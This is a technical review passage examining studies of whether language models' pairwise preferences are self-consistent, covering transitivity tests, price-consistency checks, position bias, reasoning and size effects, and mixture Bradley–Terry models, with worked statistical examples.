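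Asking about money allows a stricter test, because the size of a preference must be consistent as well as its direction. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a person's wishes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For some questions, they asked for the most this person would pay for one item. For others, they gave two items with their listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

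The answers to the two kinds of question should agree. Suppose a model puts the traveller's limit at $300 for one flight and $400 for another, and the tickets cost $250 and $300. The first ticket is worth $50 more than it costs, and the second $100 more. The second price could therefore rise by $50 before the traveller became indifferent between the two, so the model should answer "+50" when asked directly.

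Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The researchers divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of a product type and a description. For each group, they found the set of item values that best reproduced all the average answers, then tested whether the remaining misfit could be sampling noise. They could reject noise as the explanation in all nine groups for five of the models, and in four groups for the sixth, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B.

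The typical misfit was modest for flights and apartments, at 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed prices, but 19% to 45% for hotels. When Ford and colleagues compared the two kinds of question on the same pair of offers, they found a statistically significant disagreement in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Only 2% to 13% of cases were clear reversals, in which the two methods reliably favoured different offers, so the amounts were often inconsistent even where the ranking held.

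Unlike the cycle counts, this result rules out random switching between consistent valuations, with fixed probabilities, as an explanation for the failures. If a model picked one of several price lists this way for each answer, its average answers would match the weighted average of those lists. That average is itself a single price list, so the model would pass the test. Random errors that average out cannot explain the failures either. The valuations, or the probabilities of using them, must therefore change with the form of the question. One plausible cause is that only the questions about pairs show listed prices, which could pull the answers towards them.

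This conclusion has two limits. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price, which is a reasonable approximation for a flight but less so for a month's rent. The models were also estimating what somebody else would pay, so the inconsistency may be in those estimates rather than in the models' own preferences.

Counting statistically significant failures can also give a misleading ranking of models. The researchers checked whether a direct comparison of two offers matched the sum of comparisons along a path between them. Qwen failed this check in 6% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 69%, but Qwen had the largest overall misfit for both hotels and flights. Qwen's answers probably varied more, which makes a mismatch of the same size harder to detect.

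### What reasoning changes

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning on and off, and five passed more often with it on. The large gains all came from one family, GPT-5.4, whose three sizes improved by 33, 20 and 17 percentage points. Opus 4.6 gained only 4 points and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super gained 2, while GLM-4.5 lost 9.

Older models had shown the reverse. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had ten models compare summaries, search results and events in a story, and measured how often their choices among five random items contained no cycles. Random choices would contain no cycles 12% of the time. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered the score in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. GPT-3.5's score on summaries, for instance, fell from 82.5% to 63.3%.

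Liu and colleagues suggest that writing out their reasoning led the models to apply different standards to different comparisons. If so, the models had several orderings, and the reasoning determined which one they used each time. The study did not test this, though, and random error could also explain the cycles, since models that gave the same answer more often on repeated runs had fewer of them. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason, which may be why reasoning now mostly reduces cycles.

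Part of the benefit may come from weaker position effects. Wang and colleagues found that models that reason had an average position bias of 94 Elo points on the Quora questions, compared with 230 for other models. A model with no real preference between two options would choose the one in its favoured position 63% of the time with a bias of 94 points, and 79% of the time with a bias of 230. On the longer GDPval tasks, the average biases were 101 points for models that reason and 417 for the others.

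More reasoning is not always better, however. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied questions with known correct answers and divided each model's error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes. When they split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half. Yet a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced that share for every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning may therefore be a sign that the model is reasoning erratically, even if a larger budget helps on average.

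### Where size helps and where it does not

Larger models contradict themselves less often when the options are clearly different, though some of this improvement is probably just greater decisiveness. The evidence does not show that their preferences become coherent in every respect.

In the GPT-5.4 results, larger models are more accurate in direct comparisons within a ladder, in both modes. The pass rate of the curves does not rise with size, because it depends on whether seven separate comparisons with an unrelated statement are consistent with one another. These results cover only three models, and Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so size is often not the only difference between small and large models.

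In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. For the open-weight models, they read the exact probabilities of "A" and "B" from the network, so these results contain no sampling noise. They measured how often choices were transitive, whether a model treated two identical investments equally, and whether adding a clearly inferior third option left the preference between the original two unchanged. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

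| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Inferior third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |

In both families the larger model is slightly more transitive but does worse on the other two measures. Decisiveness may explain this as well. Buchanan and Foster estimated that one unit of utility moves the log-odds of a choice about four times as far in the larger Llama as in the smaller one, and twice as far in the larger Qwen. A model that turns small differences into firm choices will produce fewer accidental cycles. If it also amplifies a slight bias towards one position, it will be further from an even split when the options are identical.

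Transitivity is nearly perfect even for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which suggests that many cycles in small models come from sampling and would disappear if researchers could see the exact probabilities. But these investments have only two numerical attributes, and a simple formula that rewards return and penalises risk explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' log-odds. When outcomes mix politics, money and animal welfare, a model has far more ways to change which attributes it compares.

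The correlation that Wang and colleagues report also does not separate size from reasoning. The 11 reasoning models in their sample have an average capability score of 42, compared with 26 for the other nine. Reasoning models had weaker position biases, and strong position bias raises the cycle rate, so some of the apparent effect of capability may come from reasoning.

Hägele and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 family, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters, on the exam questions of MMLU and found that the effect of size depends on difficulty. As the models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions. On the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. The share can rise even when answers become steadier. For example, if squared bias falls from 8 to 2 and variance from 2 to 1, variance's share of the error rises from 20% to 33%.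 The measure also requires a correct answer, which most preferences lack, so it cannot replace a direct test of how size affects choices between closely ranked options.

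## Testing whether one ordering plus noise can explain the contradictions

Whether a model contradicts itself too often to have a single ordering depends on how much noise that ordering may have. Most analyses settle this by assuming a formula for the noise, such as the Bradley–Terry model. Chawla and colleagues tried to avoid the assumption. They tested whether any single set of scores could have produced a model's answers, whatever curve turns score gaps into choice probabilities, and concluded that no single ordering could. Their results count against a large family of single-ordering models, but that family excludes some, including the one that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

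### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 50% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the larger of the two rates:

if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ max(P(A,B), P(B,C)).

The stricter condition follows from having one scale. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is wider than either of the other two gaps. In a single-scale model, a wider gap never makes the higher-scoring option less likely to be chosen, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

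He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a condition between these two. Moderate transitivity requires A to beat C more often than the smaller of the two rates, unless all three rates are equal. Each condition goes with a class of models:

| Condition | Required rate of A over C in the example | Models that always obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least 50% | Any model in which the item with the higher score wins most of the time |
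| Moderate | More than 60% | Thurstonian models, even with unequal variances |
| Strong | At least 80% | Single-scale models, such as Bradley–Terry |

A violation of strong transitivity is therefore evidence against only the models in the last row, while a violation of weak transitivity is evidence against every model in the table. In the research that He and Natenzon review, people often violate strong transitivity but mostly satisfy the other two conditions.

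### How the test works

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should kill, the US city with the larger population, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. The models saw every pair in both orders under four wordings, two of which assigned the model a role, such as professional comedian. The researchers repeated each question at the model's default temperature, so the repeats were random draws, unlike the repeats at temperature zero in the study of ladders.

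The test has five steps:

1. Calculate each item's Borda score, its average win rate against the other 49.
2. Put each triple in order of Borda score, as i, j and k, and calculate its shortfall from strong transitivity: max(P(i,j), P(j,k)) − P(i,k), or zero if that is negative. Average the shortfall over all triples.
3. Fit the null model, in which the probability that i beats j is g(bᵢ − bⱼ). Here bᵢ and bⱼ are the Borda scores, and g can be any curve that never falls and equals ½ at a gap of zero.
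4. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the fitted curve, with the same number of answers per pair as the real data, and calculate the average shortfall in each.
5. Reject the null model if very few of the simulated datasets have an average shortfall as large as the real one.

For example, if i beats j 70% of the time, j beats k 80% and i beats k 65%, the shortfall is 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points. The simulations are needed because sampling noise alone produces shortfalls. If all three true rates were 80%, the observed rate for i over k would fall below the larger of the other two about two times in three, ignoring ties.

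In a single-scale model, Borda scores put the items in the right order, apart from sampling noise, but the gaps between them are approximate. An item near the top already wins almost every comparison, so a higher true score barely raises its Borda score. Chawla and colleagues justify the approximation for scores close to their average. The approximation error probably cannot explain large shortfalls but might matter for very small ones.

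### What the test found

When the researchers pooled all the answers for each pair, the test rejected the single curve for nearly every combination of model and task. They then repeated the analysis within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, refitting the curve and rerunning the simulations each time. The table shows the median excess across those eight, in percentage points. The excess is the observed average shortfall minus the average shortfall in the simulated datasets.

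| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | Population | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 | not reported |

Every excess is positive and statistically significant at the 5% level, most of them far beyond it. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model, has the largest excess on every task, but size does not fully explain the differences, since Qwen 3.6 35B has nearly as large an excess on the Moral Machine.

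The sizes of the excesses are more informative than the significance levels, because with so many pairs the test can detect tiny departures from a single curve. Qwen 3.6 35B fails the test on city populations with an excess of 0.02 percentage points, which would make no practical difference to anyone using a fitted ranking. An excess of 9 points per triple is hard to dismiss. However, the paper does not report the raw shortfalls behind the table, so readers cannot tell whether an excess of 2 points doubles the amount expected from sampling noise or adds a small fraction to it.

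Models also fail the test on populations and half-lives, where a correct ordering exists. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items. If so, uneven knowledge can also make a model fail, so failure alone does not show that a model has conflicting values.

### Wording, position and letters

Repeating the analysis with the wording fixed did not eliminate the excess contradictions. This rules out the explanation that each wording produces its own ordering and the contradictions come only from pooling the wordings.

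Fixing the order of the options leaves any position bias at full strength, because within each of the eight analyses the item that comes earlier in the researchers' list always takes the same position. That bias can break transitivity even in a model with one ordering. Suppose items X, Y and Z have scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 on a log-odds scale, and being listed first adds 1 to an item's score. If the prompt always lists X before Y and Z, and Y before Z, the model picks X over Y 57% of the time, Y over Z 57% and Z over X 60%, which is a majority cycle caused entirely by position bias.

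Pooling the two orders solves that problem if position has the same effect on every pair, because the choice probability is then an average of two rising curves, which also rises. But the pooled analysis also combines the four wordings, so neither analysis rules out both position bias and differences between wordings. Pooling the two orders within a single wording would have done so. Still, a defender of one ordering needs two separate explanations, position bias for the results within each wording and differences between wordings for the pooled results.

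The letters that label the options could affect both analyses. The researchers gave the items random letters so that a model's tendency to pick "A" would not influence the results. According to the algorithm in their appendix, however, they drew two letters for each pair and kept them for every repeat, wording and order. If a model tends to pick one of those letters, its answers about that pair will all be biased towards the same item. The simulated datasets don't include this bias, so it would count as evidence against a single ordering. The researchers state in the introduction that the results hold after controlling for label bias, but in the appendix they describe the check only as something that could be done. Drawing new letters for every question would avoid the problem.

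### One ordering can break strong transitivity

Even with perfect controls, failing the test would not rule out a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. This is true of the models they describe, in which each choice adds independent noise from one common distribution to fixed scores, but not of random utility models in general. Following one of several orderings at random is also a random utility model, as He and Natenzon define the term, and Condorcet's example shows that such a model can violate even weak transitivity. The explanation Chawla and colleagues favour therefore belongs to the class they say cannot produce the violations.

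Noise can also be independent without being identical for every item. Take a Thurstonian model with these utilities:

| Item | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

The Thurstonian formula gives these choice probabilities:

- A over B: Φ(1/0.14) ≈ 1.00
- B over C: Φ(1/10) ≈ 0.54
- A over C: Φ(2/10) ≈ 0.58

Strong transitivity requires A to beat C almost every time, but A's win rate against C is 0.58, a shortfall of about 42 percentage points. The ordering A, B, C still holds because each item beats those below it more than half the time. Moderate transitivity also holds, since 0.58 is more than 0.54, the lower of the other two win rates.

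Mazeika and colleagues fitted this kind of model in *Utility Engineering*. Chawla and colleagues cite that paper as an example of the single-ordering approach, but describe it as if the noise were the same for every item. Its utilities can still describe the choices correctly when their test detects failures of strong transitivity. A test of those utilities would simulate the 1,000 datasets from a Thurstonian model with unequal variances and check whether the excess remained.

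Item C represents an option whose value to the chooser varies widely between occasions. Denver may be such an item for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fit to the model's answers, some components rank Denver third among the 50 cities, while the largest ranks it 41st. Strong transitivity fails in 13.8% of the triples that include Denver, compared with an average of 5.7%. (An appendix gives an overall rate of 42% for the same model and task, so the two figures must use different definitions.) Several orderings that disagree mainly about Denver would produce this pattern, but so would one ordering with a very uncertain score for Denver. In the example above, C's wide variance is enough to put it above both other items in 42% of draws and below both in 54%.

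Strong transitivity can also fail because some pairs are harder to compare than others. He and Natenzon describe a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates chose it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. The inmates' majority choices match the one true order of the areas, but strong transitivity requires at least 85% in both comparisons.

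The Moral Machine task may contain similar differences in difficulty. Its items combine a type of person with the state of the crossing signal, so a pair can be two executives, one crossing legally and the other illegally. They are probably easier to compare than an executive and a pregnant woman, even if the score gap is the same in both pairs.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) compares this explanation with a mixture of different preferences. In data on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. The last figure is 23 points below the minimum that strong transitivity requires. Chocolate and fruit may be hard to compare, or some people may like fruit snacks best, and either account can reproduce the three numbers exactly. Si found that differences between people explained the choices better than differences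 in difficulty did, both over the full set of snacks and in a second dataset on judging images. This gives some support to mixtures, but the data pool many people, who can be expected to differ in taste, and it is still unclear whether a single language model resembles such a group.

The average shortfall cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the rates for a particular triple sometimes can. Si gives the example of A beating B 90% of the time, B beating C 90% and A beating C 60%. One ordering plus noise can produce these rates if A and C are hard to compare. A mixture of orderings cannot, because the probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.2, and under a mixture they can add up to at most 2.

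Singh and Davidov (2024), whose work Chawla and colleagues adapted for their null model, show in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* how much cyclic structure is compatible with an ordering when comparisons have a margin of victory. Suppose scores alone would make A beat B by 1, B beat C by 1 and A beat C by 2. A cyclic effect of size c raises the first two margins by c and lowers the third by c. Once c exceeds 0.5, the third margin is smaller than the other two, so strong transitivity fails, but A continues to beat C until c reaches 2. With c at 1, the margins are 2, 2 and 1, which do not come from scores alone but still give the ranking A, B, C.

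### Counting majority cycles

Majority cycles, which violate weak transitivity, would count against any single ordering if they occurred more often than sampling noise alone would produce. Unequal normal variances and difficult comparisons cannot create a majority cycle as long as the higher-scoring item remains more likely to win.

Even then, one technical objection is possible. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, point to a set of four dice that the statistician Bradley Efron devised:

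| Die | Faces | Average roll |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |

Die A beats die B two thirds of the time, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A equally often. The rolls are independent and each die has a fixed average, so in a sense this is one set of scores plus noise. But the noise is lopsided and differs from die to die, so the averages don't show which of two dice is more likely to win. Someone could explain contradictory preferences with a single ordering in this way, but that ordering would no longer predict choices.

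Chawla and colleagues do not report whether majority cycles exceed chance. They say in their appendix that they will give results for weak transitivity, but their results table has columns only for strong stochastic transitivity (SST) and "MST". "MST" looks like moderate stochastic transitivity, but they describe the measure in the caption as a multiplicative cycle residual. It appears to test the rule that a cycle through three options is as likely in one direction (A over B, B over C, C over A) as in the other. Only Bradley–Terry models have to obey that rule, so breaking it is weaker evidence against a single ordering than a majority cycle would be.

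The paper shows one cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's answers, among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. But if sampling noise turned even one triple in a thousand into a cycle, a task with 19,600 triples would contain about 20 cycles.

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred, using 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples formed a majority cycle. Tossing a coin for every comparison would give 25%, and datasets simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry scores had between 16.1% and 19.9%. Every model produced fewer cycles than its own simulation, so the film data give no evidence that the models' preferences are less consistent than a single noisy ordering would predict.

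But the comparison depends on what counts as noise. Jee and Shaw set the temperature to zero, and three of the models gave the same answer every time in a check with repeated questions. Sampling noise can therefore explain few of the cycles in those models. Most must come from something repeatable, such as peculiarities in how a model compares two particular films, or from the order of the options, which varied at random between questions. The Bradley–Terry simulation treats all departures from the single ordering as random error, so it allows for many cycles. The same data count against a single ordering if sampling noise is the only error allowed. Jee and Shaw also chose many pairs because the films had similar scores, which raises the cycle rate, so their figures can't be compared with the rate below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues report for random triples.

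Chawla and colleagues' data are better suited to the question because they cover every pair and include repeated random answers. Counting the majority cycles in these data and comparing the count with those in the same 1,000 simulated datasets would need no new experiment.

Finding no excess in that count would not prove that the model has an ordering. Most tests of weak transitivity assume that the condition holds and look for evidence against it, so too few answers can make any model appear transitive. The test in Toyoda (2026), *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that at least one triple violates the condition, and rejects this only if every triple is clearly transitive. At the 5% level, the highest-ranked item in each triple must beat the lowest-ranked in at least 15 of 20 answers, or 61 of 100. Neighbouring items in a list of 50 will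 often fall short of that, so confirming a complete ordering could take hundreds of answers for each close pair.

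## Fitting a small number of orderings

Several lists of scores might reproduce a language model's answers when one list cannot. After rejecting a single list, Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that switches between up to five lists, and it often predicted new choices better than one list did. The number of lists a language model really uses is much less certain.

### Drawing a component, then an answer

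The method is a noise-augmented mixture Bradley–Terry model. It treats each choice between items i and j as a short random process:

1. Draw a component. Component k comes up with probability πₖ, its weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. With probability αₖ, ignore the items and toss a fair coin.
3. Otherwise, follow the component's scores. Item i wins with probability σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ), where θᵢₖ is the score of item i in component k and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function.

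Averaging over the components gives the choice probability:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ].

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard mixture. Chawla and colleagues added a coin toss to it because language models sometimes pick at random when a choice is hard. The coin toss moves all of a component's probabilities towards one half, but a single component is still a single-scale model and always satisfies strong transitivity.

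Two components together need not, as this invented example shows. The question is which of two cities has more people. Component 1 has a weight of 0.6 and an α of 0.1, and scores Chicago 2, Boston 0 and Denver −2. Component 2 has a weight of 0.4 and an α of 0.2, and scores Denver 2, Chicago 0 and Boston −2. In component 1, Chicago leads Boston by 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so Chicago is chosen with probability 0.1/2 + 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.84. The same calculation gives the other entries.

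| Choice | Component 1 | Component 2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago over Boston | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Boston over Denver | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Chicago over Denver | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

Strong transitivity requires Chicago to beat Denver at least 83% of the time, but the mixture gives 64%. The two components agree about Chicago and Boston, so the 19-point shortfall comes entirely from their disagreement about Denver.

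### From win counts to a number of components

The fitting procedure estimates the weights, coin probabilities and scores from the number of wins in each pair. With five components and 50 items, the mixture has 254 free parameters, compared with 49 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

A model that flexible could easily end up with unnecessary components, so the fit starts from a prior that favours a few large ones. This stick-breaking prior gives the first component a random share of the total weight, the second a random share of the rest, and so on until the fifth gets whatever remains. In simulations, Chawla and colleagues tried two settings of the prior, under which the first component's weight averages 91% or 67% of the total. The prior therefore works against a fit that spreads its weight evenly over five components.

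They summarise the weights in an effective component count:

exp( −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ ).

The count is 1 when one component has all the weight, and n when n components have equal weight. The weights in the city example, 0.6 and 0.4, give 1.96, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. A count of about 2 can mean two equal components, or one large component and several small ones.

### How many components the fits use

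The table shows the average effective count for each model and task. An asterisk marks fits that Chawla and colleagues flag because the fitting algorithm did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | Population | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
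| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In 19 of the 28 fits, the count is at least 1.6. The reported intervals are narrow (4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek on the moral dilemmas), but they assume that the mixture model is correct, which is the point in dispute.

The component counts only partly fit the idea that components are competing value systems, which would predict more of them for moral dilemmas and jokes than for factual questions. Moral dilemmas have the highest average count, at 2.8, but jokes average 2.0, below the factual questions about half-lives (2.4) and city populations (2.3). No model has a consistently low or high count across tasks either. Gemma 4 31B has a single component on three tasks and about three on jokes, while OLMo has nearly five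 on populations and one on half-lives.

### People and the two Gemma models

For the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to existing answers from participants in the Moral Machine experiment. The human answers split into three components, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15% and an effective count of 2.57.

Gemma 4 31B's single ranking favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Chawla and colleagues call this a vulnerability-protective ethic. The largest human component has a similar ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). The second human component largely reverses these priorities, favoring doctors, executives and people who cross legally over children and pregnant women. The smallest has almost no correlation with Gemma 4's ranking.

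The human data are a useful check on the method because a crowd of people certainly contains more than one moral ranking. They also show that the counts are rough. The method finds three components in the human data, but each must summarise many people whose rankings differ in detail. Four of the seven language models, including DeepSeek-R1 14B, have higher counts than the public. That model is unlikely to contain a wider range of moral rankings than a large crowd, so the count probably also depends on how many answers there are and how well the assumed curves fit them.

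Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller relative of Gemma 4, has two main components, and neither matches an ethic found in the human data. One of them spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a stroller. The two Gemma models' overall rankings are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Chawla and colleagues take Gemma 4's agreement with the largest human component as a success for alignment, consistent with reports that larger models match human preferences better. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, because it covers only two models, which also differ in generation and training. Gemma 3's components also cast doubt on the claim that each component represents a coherent system of values, since a ranking that protects pregnant women and sacrifices infants may be a by-product of the fit.

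### Agreement that overall rankings hide

An overall ranking averages over a model's components, so two models can have similar overall rankings and still have components that disagree. Chawla and colleagues report this for Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B on the moral dilemmas. They also find that DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different overall rankings although some of their components agree. Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS agree in both their overall rankings and their components, while OLMo and Qwen 2.5 14B disagree in both.

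If the components are real, a person who asks a question once gets an answer from one component, which may not be the one that contributes most to the average. A company that chose between two models by their overall rankings would miss this possibility.

Some of the hidden agreement could arise by chance, though. Two models with five components each have 25 pairs to compare. With 50 items, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the highest of 25 such correlations would average about 0.28. A pair is evidence of a shared ordering only if its correlation is much higher than that and both components are themselves trustworthy.

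### Several components on questions of fact

A model with accurate knowledge should need only one component to compare city populations, and three of the seven models have close to one. Chawla and colleagues again attribute the other models' higher counts to confusion about particular items. For example, two of DeepSeek's components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank Denver 3rd, while the rest rank it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Qwen 2.5 14B is similarly inconsistent about Louisville, the 24th largest.

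On half-lives, they also suggest that models with partial knowledge get confused in several ways and so need several components, while models that know very little fall back on one uninformative ranking. This may be true, but then a single component would indicate knowledge on one factual task and ignorance on the other, so the number of components alone can't show which models know the answers. Correlating each fitted ranking with the true half-lives would show this.

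The existing answers are enough to test whether DeepSeek's inconsistency about Denver comes from switching between components or from one uncertain estimate of the city's population. Denver's scores in the different components are about 25 units apart on the log-odds scale, so each component's answer is practically certain. If DeepSeek switches between components, Denver should win about 41% of its comparisons with any city that every component places well between 3rd and 41st, whatever that city's size. If DeepSeek has one uncertain estimate, Denver's win rate should normally rise gradually as its opponents get smaller.

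Confusion about an item can also come from how a model compares it with others. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models to compare items on ten quantities, such as the population of cities and the length of rivers, and separately asked them for the numbers. The models' comparisons often contradicted their own numbers. Three superficial cues influenced their choices: which item came first, which was more famous, and which had a name more closely associated with words such as "longest". For the smallest models, a simple formula using only these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

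A model that sometimes compares numbers and sometimes fame would have two orderings, and Denver might well rank higher by fame than by population. A mixture would suit such a model only if the switching did not depend on the pair. Lehmann and colleagues found that the largest models they tested, with 32 billion parameters, relied on their numbers more when those numbers were accurate, so the method of comparison depends on the two cities, as in Tversky's example of the employer. A mixture has the same weights for every pair, so it can only approximate such a rule and may need several components to do so.

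Some evidence also suggests that factual errors are more stable than random switching would make them. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o made consistent mistakes across different wordings and languages, but that very different prompts relying on the same facts often produced inconsistent results. The consistent mistakes fit a single mistaken ranking, while the inconsistent results suggest that a large enough change of context can bring out a different one.

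### Predicting pairs the fit has not seen

A mixture with 254 parameters will almost always fit its training data better than a model with 49. To test for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the same model with a coin toss, and the mixture. They divided the 1,225 pairs at random into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the win rates in the fifth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. They scored each model by the squared difference between predicted and observed win rates, which is stricter than counting correctly predicted majorities.

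In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as the two simpler models. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and populations. This is the best evidence in the paper for a richer model, because fitting the peculiarities of individual pairs cannot help a model predict pairs it was not fitted to.

In nine of the 14 fits for jokes and populations, the effective number of components is between 1.6 and 4.9. This contradicts Chawla and colleagues, who describe the fits on those two tasks as close to a single component and say that the mixture does better exactly where the data warrant it. Many of the extra components apparently added little to the predictions, so it is doubtful that they correspond to separate orderings.

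Where the mixture does predict better, a single ordering with a more flexible form might do just as well. Suppose a language model has one ordering but also a position bias, so that being listed first adds 3 to an item's log-odds of being chosen. Averaged over both presentation orders, an item with a score lead of 1 wins 55% of the time, and an item with a lead of 4 wins 87%. In a Bradley–Terry model, log-odds grow in proportion to the score gap, so a fit that matches the 55% predicts only 69% for the larger lead. A mixture of two orderings that disagree about close items and agree about distant ones can partly reproduce the true pattern, so it could predict new pairs better even though only one ordering exists.

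Chawla and colleagues could have made a fairer comparison by using the rising curve from their transitivity test to predict the held-out pairs. A Thurstonian model with unequal variances would be another good baseline.

Other alternatives to the mixture don't assume an ordering. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) proposes a family of models in which a few hidden attributes determine each choice probability. In a simple version, each item has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds of choosing i over j are xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ. If every y equals 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Other values can produce a cycle like the one in rock, paper, scissors. For 50 items, this version needs about 100 numbers, fewer than half as many as the mixture. If it predicted the held-out pairs as well as the mixture does, the mixture's held-out gains would be no reason to prefer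 switching between orderings as the explanation.

### Counts close to the limit

DeepSeek's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas and OLMo's 4.86 on populations are almost as high as a five-component model allows. Counts this high require nearly equal weights, such as 25%, 23%, 20%, 17% and 15%, which give 4.91. Allowing more components might have produced higher counts, but Chawla and colleagues do not report such fits.

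They did check whether the procedure can recover known components, using synthetic choices generated from the mixture model itself. They varied the number of components, their similarity and the frequency of coin tosses. With one component, the recovery was almost perfect. In an example with five components, the correlation between true and estimated scores was still 0.95. The procedure recovered the weights well but underestimated the coin probabilities and made most of its errors in the smallest components.

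Recovery failed when coin tosses dominated the answers, and also when there were many components with highly correlated scores. The second problem may arise in the real data, since Chawla and colleagues expect different ethical outlooks to agree on most dilemmas. They state that recovery is reliable for up to four components, but their simulations used one, two, three and five. Fits with around four components therefore have less support than the paper suggests.

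A larger gap in the simulations is that all the synthetic answers came from a mixture of the assumed form, so they do not test how the procedure performs when that assumption is wrong. A more informative test would generate answers from a single ordering with unequal variances or a position bias, then check how many components the procedure finds.

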